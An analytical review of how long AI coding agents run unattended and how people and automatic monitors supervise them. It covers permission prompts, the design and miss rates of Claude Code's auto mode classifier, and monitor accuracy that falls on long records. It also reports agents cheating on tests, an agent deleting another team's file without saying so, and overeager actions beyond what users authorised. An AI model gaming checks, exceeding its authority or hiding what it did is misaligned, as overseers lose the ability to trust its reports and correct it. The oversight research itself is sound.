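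Newcomers can lower this percentile without anyone changing their habits. If 0.1% of experienced users' turns last over 45 minutes and newcomers never have such a turn, adding enough newcomers to double the number of turns halves the share to 0.05%. The earlier rise could also partly reflect a change in who was using Claude Code and for what.

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* offers a check from outside Anthropic. In the spring of 2026, Jellyfish, which measures the productivity of software teams, collected its customers' automatic usage records from Claude Code.

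| Length of a turn | Anthropic, early 2026 | Jellyfish, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 45 seconds | 1 minute |
| 95th percentile | – | 8 minutes |
| 99th percentile | – | 27 minutes |
| 99.9th percentile | About 42 minutes | 94 minutes |

The medians are consistent, because Jellyfish records turns in whole minutes, with a minimum of one. The longest turns differ by a factor of two, but this doesn't prove that people doubled the time they let agents work. Jellyfish ends a turn just before the next human input, so its figure may include time after the agent had finished. Its data also come from its customers, which are companies, while Anthropic's data cover everyone who uses Claude Code interactively.

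Anthropic's figures cover only interactive sessions. They leave out runs started by a script or schedule, which probably include many of the longest unattended runs. Jellyfish did not separate such runs from interactive ones, and its data may include some. That could be another reason its longest turns last longer than Anthropic's.

### How much of that time the agent works

An agent can spend much of a long run waiting. In a small sample of the longest turns in its data, Jellyfish Research found one agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for automated checks to finish. Another resumed every ten minutes to look for changes and produced nothing.

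Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, measured how Claude Code agents spent one night working on an iPhone app. They built 11 features in 14.6 hours, one after another. The model was working for only 26% of that time, or about 3.8 hours. Test suites, builds, checks in a phone simulator and idle periods took up the rest. After a few changes to the process, the next run produced twice as many features, though the result might have differed without those changes. Either way, run time is a poor measure of how much an agent does.

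According to Inc. Russia, Anthropic found that agents spent 80% of the time in its employees' Claude sessions waiting for a person to respond.

In Jellyfish's data, the longest 0.1% of turns averaged 0.4 commits (saved sets of code changes) each, so at least 60% of them produced none. That average was about 20 times the average for turns below the 90th percentile in length. But the longest turns lasted at least 94 times as long as the median turn, so they probably produced fewer commits per minute.

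### How much an agent does per instruction

Idle time doesn't affect a count of actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, an instruction led to about ten actions, such as reading a file, editing code or running a command. Some instructions led to more than 100.

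If an action is roughly one tool call, Cursor's old cap of 25 would not have interrupted the average instruction. It would have interrupted the longer chains, which people most want to leave unattended.

People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Claude took about eight actions per instruction when the user controlled the execution, and about 16 when Claude did most of the planning.

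Agents also took more actions per instruction when users knew more about the task, with about five for novices and 12 for experts. Much of this gap seems to come from differences in what the two groups were doing. When Anthropic controlled for the kind and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each of the four steps from novice to expert added 9% to the number of actions. That compounds to 41% more actions for experts than for novices, compared with about 140% more in the raw figures.

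Experts' sessions succeeded more often too. Anthropic counted a success as verified only if the session contained hard evidence of it, such as passing tests or committed code. Novices reached this standard in 15% of sessions, and users of intermediate skill or better in 28% to 33%. But Claude judged both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript. It based the expertise rating partly on whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a smooth session may have made its user look more expert.

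GitHub Copilot's figures suggest that whole sessions are much longer than single instructions. МирТесен's *Масштабное исследование GitHub Copilot раскрыло особенности ИИ-агентов в кодинге*, a short Russian summary of a study of Copilot, gives totals for June 2026 of 13 million sessions, 761 million model calls and 95 trillion tokens, or about 59 model calls per session and 125,000 tokens per call. A minority of very long sessions could dominate these averages. Even so, the typical token in Copilot's traffic belongs to a request that would fill much of a 200,000-token window.

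### How habits change with experience

People give Claude Code more freedom as they use it more. In the February study, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Growing trust is one explanation. Another is that Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, and some people may have taken a while to change the setting. The later figure also describes unusually heavy users. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent would probably have stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions.

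Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action in advance to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. A user who approves every action has less reason to interrupt. But Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also give Claude harder tasks. Longer turns, too, contain more actions that could prompt an interruption. The rates alone can't show whether these users supervise well.

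Claude stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and the difference grows with task complexity. It asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for these stops and interruptions, using 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
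| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
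| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

A higher cap on tool calls would not prevent any of these stops. A user who wants a longer run could avoid some of them by choosing an approach and providing access beforehand. Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to ask at the right moment, so how often it asks doesn't show how well it judges its own uncertainty.

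On its API, which other companies use to build their own agents, Anthropic found that people were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The sample contained 998,481 tool calls, nearly half of them in software engineering. Anthropic could not link the calls into runs, so the data don't show how long the agents worked.

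### Whether models could handle more autonomy

Anthropic describes a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. Its best evidence is that the longest turns grew smoothly, even between model releases. If the models' abilities had set the limit, turn length should have jumped whenever a better model came out. The smooth growth suggests that people were learning to trust models that could already have worked for longer.

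Other explanations fit the same curve. Users may switch to a new model gradually, which would spread its effect over weeks. Anthropic also kept improving the harness. Its chart shows a seven-day average, which blurs any sudden change. A longer turn is also not necessarily successful.

The later rise was also less smooth. In Jellyfish's data, the 99.9th percentile for Opus 4.6 stayed between about 70 and 100 minutes. For Opus 4.7, it climbed above 150 minutes soon after the first users adopted the model, then settled near 90. The jump suggests that new models affect how long people let agents run, and people may have tried unusually ambitious tasks while the model was new. But Jellyfish Research goes too far in concluding that Opus 4.7 extended long runs, because the two models differed little after the figure fell.

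Anthropic also reports that, among its own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the most difficult tasks doubled. But Anthropic released better models during those months, so staff may have intervened less because Claude needed less help. If so, autonomy and ability rose together, and the figures are not evidence for or against unused ability. The intervention figure also covers all sessions, whereas the success rate covers only the most difficult tasks.

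The comparison with METR's time horizon is weaker still. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, while only one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. An agent working seven times as fast as a person would finish such a task in about 42 minutes, so the two figures could describe the same amount of work. Anthropic warns that the figures are not directly comparable and says in a footnote that it doesn't reason across them, but it concludes in the main text that together they suggest people give models less latitude than the models can handle.

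The short median is not evidence of unused ability either. If someone asks what a function does and Claude answers in 45 seconds, the user has not cut its work short. To demonstrate an overhang, researchers could give users the same model and similar tasks, randomly assign some of them to leave the agent alone until it stops, and compare their results with those of users who intervene as usual.

Anthropic also has a financial interest in the answer, because it earns more when customers use its model more. The elapsed times come from automatic records and are probably reliable. Claude rated success, complexity and human involvement, and privacy rules prevented staff from checking those ratings against the conversations.

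Outsiders have had limited opportunities to check such data. METR examined Anthropic's internal evidence on how much AI speeds up the company's research and published its conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### OpenAI's figures for research tasks

OpenAI's researchers give coding agents tasks throughout the day, and OpenAI has published an estimate of how many the agents complete on their own. This estimate is closer to a success rate for real work.

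| Human time the task would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

In September, OpenAI explained the method behind an earlier version of these estimates. An AI agent examined the researchers' sessions, estimated how long each task would have taken a person, and judged whether the coding agent had succeeded. OpenAI counted only tasks for which it could find the true outcome, so the rates may not apply to work whose success is hard to establish.

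The estimates of human time are another source of error. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* reports that METR compared similar estimates by Claude with developers' known times and found a correlation. This supports the general approach, although the comparison tested a different company's model. The estimates would also correlate with the true times if the model consistently doubled them, but many tasks would then be in the wrong row of the table.

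Researchers changed what they delegated between March and October, so better models may not explain the whole increase. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If a researcher went from an equal split of these two types of task to three-quarters monitoring, the average success rate would rise from 52% to about 66% with no improvement in the agent. For broader categories of work between August and October, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

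In its September report, OpenAI found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers used an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays of agent time per person per day in October. That is nearly 46 hours, equivalent to almost two agents running around the clock. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) adds that this was 11 times the figure for May. More than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at their daily peak, so much of the total comes from parallel work and doesn't show how long any single agent worked on its own.

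Anthropic's nearest equivalent measures how much of the work Claude leads, meaning that it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic said Claude was not fully autonomous in any area it measured.

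### Naam's case that real work lags behind benchmarks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that forecasts based on METR's chart overestimate agents. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Projections from general capability scores put those lengths at roughly nine and six hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

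Part of that gap comes from the projections, which assume that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The longest 80% horizon Naam shows from METR's own chart is Claude Mythos Preview's four hours, 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes.

The programmers METR times are also new to the project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. A full tenfold difference would reduce his gaps of 33 and 41 to about three and four. The true difference is uncertain, but some gap is likely to remain. Lee points out that tasks at work often depend on other tasks and other people, and that the goal can change along the way.

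Naam also argues that progress on real work is much slower than forecast, a conclusion that depends on the 80% threshold. As a rough check, the table below shows the results of fitting METR's type of curve to OpenAI's two success rates for each month. The fit treats the tasks as three and six hours long, near the middle of their ranges.

| Task length from the fitted curve | March 2026 | October 2026 |
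|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

The length for 50% success grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, a rate of one doubling every five months, while the length for 80% success hardly changed. A curve fitted to two points is crude, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data, but the October result is close to Naam's.

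Some failures on real tasks have little to do with an agent's ability, since a researcher may ask for something ambiguous or impossible, or a tool may break. If 10% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for such cases, and says the uncertainty doesn't change his main conclusions.

His argument weakens the case for a deployment overhang. If an agent can reliably finish only 16 minutes of human work, people have good reason to check on it early. At five times human speed, it would finish that work in about three minutes. The median Claude Code turn is shorter than that, but one turn in 20 in Jellyfish's data lasts more than eight minutes, so some users already leave agents alone for longer than this standard would justify. However, AI research is probably harder than most of what people ask Claude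 Code to do, and agents may be reliable for longer on routine programming.

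## Studies of how long runs are supervised

If agents are reliable only for short stretches of work, someone has to check on them, and a cap on tool calls is the simplest way to force a check. The cap pauses the run after a fixed number of calls, regardless of whether the next call would read a file or delete a database.

In a run of 200 calls with one destructive call at a random point, a cap of 25 calls pauses the run seven times, so the chance that a pause falls directly before the destructive call is 3.5%. Even then, the person would need to know what the agent was about to do, which a call count doesn't show.

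A cap works better against mistakes that build up. If the agent misunderstands its task at a random point, it makes on average about 12 more calls before the next pause, or about 100 if the only review is at the end. The person still has to notice the mistake during the pause, and some users who complained about Cursor's "Continue" button wanted software to press it for them.

### Seven ways to supervise a run

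The alternatives differ in what they react to, such as the type of action, the amount spent or the finished code.

| Method | What it catches | What it misses | Human work as the run gets longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call cap | Loops and wrong directions, if the person looks | A harmful action between two pauses | One decision per block of calls |
| Permission by type of action | Listed actions, such as shell commands | Harm from unlisted actions, and requests the person approves without reading | Grows with the number of listed actions |
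| Sandbox (an isolated environment) | Actions that reach outside the boundary | Faulty work inside it, or a boundary that is too wide | Mostly set-up, plus a decision for each new kind of access |
| Spending cap | Expensive loops | Damage that costs little to do | None until the run reaches the cap |
| Restore points | Nothing, but they let a person undo damage | Leaked data, sent emails and anything outside the saved copy | Little, unless something goes wrong |
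| Automatic check of each action | Actions the checker recognises as risky | Actions it misjudges | Grows with the blocks that the agent can't resolve |
| Review at the end | Faults visible in the result | Actions that leave no trace in the code, and harm already done | Grows with the amount of new code |

If 60 of the 200 calls need approval, a person has to answer 60 prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites a finding by Anthropic that letting the agent act freely inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. That reduction would leave about ten of the 60. Sandboxing works only if the user has configured the sandbox correctly. Telling the agent to always allow a command also reduces prompts, but gradually widens what the agent can do unchecked.

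A person who judges each action separately can also miss what the actions add up to. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) studies approval in cases where individually acceptable steps together do something the rules forbid. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners described agents that did more than they were asked but stayed inside the workspace they were allowed to use, so a sandbox would not have stopped them either.

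Restore points let a person using the other methods repair a mistake even after discovering it late. They have to be stored where the agent cannot access them, as the lost backups at PocketOS showed.

### How people answer permission prompts

Claude Code users approve nearly every permission request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported an approval rate of 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. Most requests are for routine commands, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. If one request in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99%.

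Anthropic therefore tested how often people catch a dangerous command. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic check, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

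The testers caught only six commands that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), less than one percentage point more than auto mode alone.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. The overall refusal rate probably understates how careful people are with their own work, because nothing in the test environment belonged to the testers. Anthropic's financial interest in longer runs is relevant here too.

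Users' habits outside the experiment are consistent with its results. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a permission prompt, and nearly all of those users had a rule broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Some practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review under time pressure. A user who approves everything may therefore be tired or in a hurry, and doesn't necessarily trust the agent.

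*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 of these, the agent had permission to act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt gave the user too little information. Approval prompts usually show a command but not its effect on the files, so even an attentive user may be unable to judge whether to approve it.

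People look more closely at some requests than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, though they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it has errors. People may engage more with plans because they are easier to understand than shell commands and come up less often.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Auto mode sorts actions by how much harm they could do. Claude can read and search files without a check, and can edit files inside the project without one because the user can review and undo those changes with version control. Nearly everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, which is also a language model.

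The classifier works in two stages. A fast first stage answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second stage reasons about the action before deciding. Both stages receive the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but not Claude's explanations, so those explanations can't influence whether the classifier approves an action.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person for approval. If a script started the run and nobody is there to answer, the run ends.

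Anthropic published these error rates for the original version:

| Type of error | Test cases | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a harmless action | 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Allowing an overeager action | 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Allowing an attempt to send data out | 1,000 artificial cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one where Claude tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. The second stage prevents most unnecessary interruptions but misses dangerous actions more often. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a 200-call run would have about 0.8 wrongly blocked calls, and each would usually require only another attempt.

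The 17% is less certain because it comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip permission checks, but arguably a step back for those who review every action carefully. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

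Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since publishing those rates. In tests by Apollo Research, a company that studies AI safety, the share of artificial attacks that auto mode missed fell from 12% to 7%. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tested whether malicious text in web pages and files could hijack an agent. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models it tested with auto mode on. But an average of only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so the models themselves provided nearly all of the protection. Automatic review had a clearer effect in OpenAI's Codex, where it cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.0% to 5.8%.

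Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of work they did in each.

Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much worse result from a stress test, in which auto mode missed 81% of risky actions across 128 ambiguous scenarios about running and deploying software. The test concentrated on hard cases, so the 81%, like the 11% from the experiment with clearly dangerous commands, is not a miss rate for ordinary work. Auto mode seems good at stopping obvious dangers but much less reliable when the user's intention is unclear.

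### Human review when code changes double

Permission checks apply while the agent works. A colleague then usually reviews its code as a pull request (a proposed set of changes) before it becomes part of a product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens to this review when AI increases the volume of code.

Researchers followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company met the goal in the tenth month, and by then it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

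| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Automatic AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, partly because there were more developers. The number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. People reviewed roughly 2.4 times as many pull requests as before, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. For every 100 pull requests at the start, 11 of which had no human review, there were 310 at the end, 99 of which had none.

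Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comment. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while silent approvals roughly doubled.

Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The company may previously have reviewed more than it needed to, or the damage may take longer to appear, because nobody undoes a change until they notice a fault. He and colleagues say their measures miss outages, undiscovered defects and code that is hard to maintain.

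The study covers one company that was enthusiastic about AI and did not limit spending on it. It counted pull requests, not the length of agent runs. Longer runs would probably add to the pressure, because they can produce larger changes. After the company set its target, AI-authored pull requests were already larger than others (a median of 66 changed lines against 41) and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge.

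*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and this share stayed level as agents spread. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so a small number of prolific people probably caused it.

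Among people who ran whole fleets of agents, the share of pull requests reviewed by colleagues fell below 30%. But that share was already only about half in early 2024, before agents were in use, so more than half of the gap between this group and other developers was already there.

### How developers follow and check a run

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, in the summer of 2025. The developers supervised an agent by setting limits beforehand, planning the work with the agent, watching it run and reviewing the result.

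The developers rarely watched their agents work. Most looked at the agent's reasoning only when something seemed wrong, and a few relied on rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Correcting an agent partway through often failed. One developer said that an agent did not get back on track even when given the right information, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the instruction and start again.

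The developers talked about reviewing the result more than any other kind of supervision. They found an agent's code harder to understand than their own, and after each correction they felt they had to reread everything in case the agent had changed something else. To save time, some took the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Both shortcuts would miss the silent failures that Gorman describes.

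These developers mostly gave agents small tasks, which may explain why they saw little need to supervise them. Day-long runs would make the shortcuts more tempting and riskier.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers a year later. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without checking it closely. Their code review can miss harmful actions, because an agent can delete data or read a password without leaving a trace in the code.

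Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. They may use agents more and so see both more incidents and more approval prompts. Either way, knowing the danger doesn't seem to be enough to keep people attentive.

Most respondents said agents had lightened their workload, but many found supervision mentally demanding. Wu and colleagues also asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy. In more than half of the answers, respondents wanted agents with clear limits, visible actions or reversible effects. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

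Reading the complete record of a long run is seldom practical. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of agents doing AI research that generated almost 13 million tokens, which would take a person about 600 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The paper's software shows the agents' actions, token use and subagents on one timeline and has a model label each phase of the work. A reviewer can go from any label to the original text to check it. The reviewer reads far less this way, but can miss an important passage if the labels leave it out.

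### How often agents cheat

Tests and an agent's own report help a reviewer only if the agent did the work honestly. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results on reward hacking, a kind of cheating that METR also tests for. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
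|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The rates for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash are from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) includes scenarios other than tampering with tests. In one, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. A reviewer who checked only the free space would have concluded that the agent had succeeded.

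Low rates still matter to someone who runs many agents. In 100 independent runs, the chance that at least one involves cheating is 55% at a rate of 0.8% per run and 98% at 4.1%. But Gray Swan chose its scenarios to measure cheating, and everyday coding may offer fewer opportunities to cheat. The tracker also doesn't break the rates down by length of run. A longer run gives an agent more chances to cheat, but also more time to finish the job properly.

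The choice of model can therefore affect how much supervision a run needs. If an agent cheats in one run out of 100, a team could reasonably check only a sample of its finished runs. If the agent cheats in half of its runs, the team would have to check every result, which removes much of the benefit of leaving the agent alone.

### Automatic monitors and long records

People can't read everything an agent produces, so developers increasingly use one language model to monitor another. The monitor reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and can block an action or alert a person. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that monitors should detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies. It adds that the limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood.

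AISI has been measuring how easy new models are to monitor before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make monitoring work are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) links this to agents taking on longer tasks with more autonomy. Developers are relying more on monitoring even as it weakens, because they can't yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended.

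Few studies have measured how a monitor's accuracy changes with the length of the record. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven models as monitors on artificial agent records of 2 to 64 turns, with the important detail in the middle. When monitors had the information they needed to answer correctly, their average accuracy fell steadily as the records got longer.

That average combined very different results. Some models stayed accurate at every length, but two that were nearly perfect on short records did barely better than guessing on long ones. A company that tests its monitor only on brief exchanges could therefore be relying on one that fails in long runs. Sixty-four turns is short compared with the runs that built the browser or the compiler.

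In Anthropic's experiment with the paid testers, auto mode blocked a steady share of dangerous commands however long the session had lasted, while human performance fell. One reason may be that its classifier reads a much shorter record, which leaves out Claude's messages and the tool results. When Anthropic had tried including them, the classifier did worse at detecting overeager actions. But each dangerous command in the experiment with the testers was recognisable on its own, so the steady block rate doesn't show that the classifier would notice harm that develops over many steps.

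### The dispute over mandatory pauses

People who favour mandatory pauses can cite the interviews. If developers rarely watch their agents, being able to interrupt them does little good, whereas a pause guarantees a chance to look. A pause also happens even when the agent and any classifier both misjudge the situation, and it limits how much work an agent can build on an unnoticed mistake.

Opponents answer that a chance to look does little good if people press the button automatically, as the testers increasingly did. People might pay more attention to seven pauses in 200 calls than to 60 prompts, but none of the studies above measured this. A fixed count is also a poor guide to when an agent needs help. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that longer runs could look more or less successful, depending on whether the analysis controlled for the agent or for the difficulty of the task.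 The way an agent started was more informative. Agents that read the relevant code before editing it succeeded more often, and this was visible within the first ten steps.

Agents could instead pause when a person has something definite to judge. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users, of whom 11 preferred the agent to check in at important milestones and two wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected happened. The users worried most about subtle bugs that get through review, and next about losing their own understanding of the code. Pausing at milestones could help with both, because the person sees each finished piece of work while it is still small enough to understand.

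One argument for letting agents run with fewer approvals is that it saves people time. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* argues that approving every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. With auto mode, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Business customers who use auto mode also produce about 25% more pull requests, though the most active developers may have adopted it first. Supporters can also argue that people who no longer answer routine prompts have more attention for the plan and the result. Experienced users let Claude act without approval more often than newcomers do, and they also interrupt it more often.

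However, someone has to be present to interrupt an agent. A developer who leaves four agents running overnight won't see a mistake until morning, and a destructive command can finish before anyone reads it. Even a person who notices in time may not be able to stop the agent, as Yue found with the email inbox. A sandbox and restore points make late intervention good enough for edits to code in a repository, but they don't help with leaked data or a message sent to a customer.

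It is therefore better to pause an agent based on whether its next action can be undone than on how many calls it has made. In a sandbox with good restore points, stopping every 25 calls slows the work and prevents little except wasted effort. Stopping before an irreversible action is worthwhile even at call 3, but the person needs to see what the action will do, and these requests have to be rare enough that people keep reading them.

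### Measurements that would decide it

The two sides disagree mainly about how people behave, which an experiment could measure. Researchers could give developers the same agent and the same long tasks, then randomly assign each developer to one of four setups, in which the agent pauses every 25 calls, pauses at milestones, stops only before irreversible actions, or runs freely unless the developer presses a button to interrupt it. Each run would contain a few planted mistakes, some that cause harm immediately and others that do so only if later work builds on them.

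The most important results would be the share of mistakes that people caught before harm occurred and the minutes of attention this took. Without the time figure, the method with the most interruptions could look best simply because it used the most human time. The researchers would also need to count false alarms and finished tasks, since a developer who stops every run would catch every mistake. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* is a model for part of this. It divides 80 volunteers among four approval screens, records their decisions and how long they take, and includes legitimate requests so that participants can't do well by refusing everything.

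About 100 people per group would usually be enough to detect an increase in the catch rate from 14%, as in Anthropic's experiment, to 30%. The trial would have to last weeks, because developers may pay attention to a new kind of pause at first and later respond to it out of habit. It should also use the developers' own projects, so that they have a reason to care about the outcome, with a safe copy in place of the real systems.

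The decisive figure for free running is how quickly a person notices a problem and stops the agent, compared with how quickly the damage spreads. Companies that operate agents could estimate this from their records of interruptions. They could also publish their monitors' miss rates separately for runs of 25, 200 and 2,000 calls, covering both harm that develops over many steps and single dangerous commands. To assess review at the end of a run, researchers could follow human-reviewed and unreviewed code for a year or more and count security flaws and outages, which the study by He and colleagues could not do.
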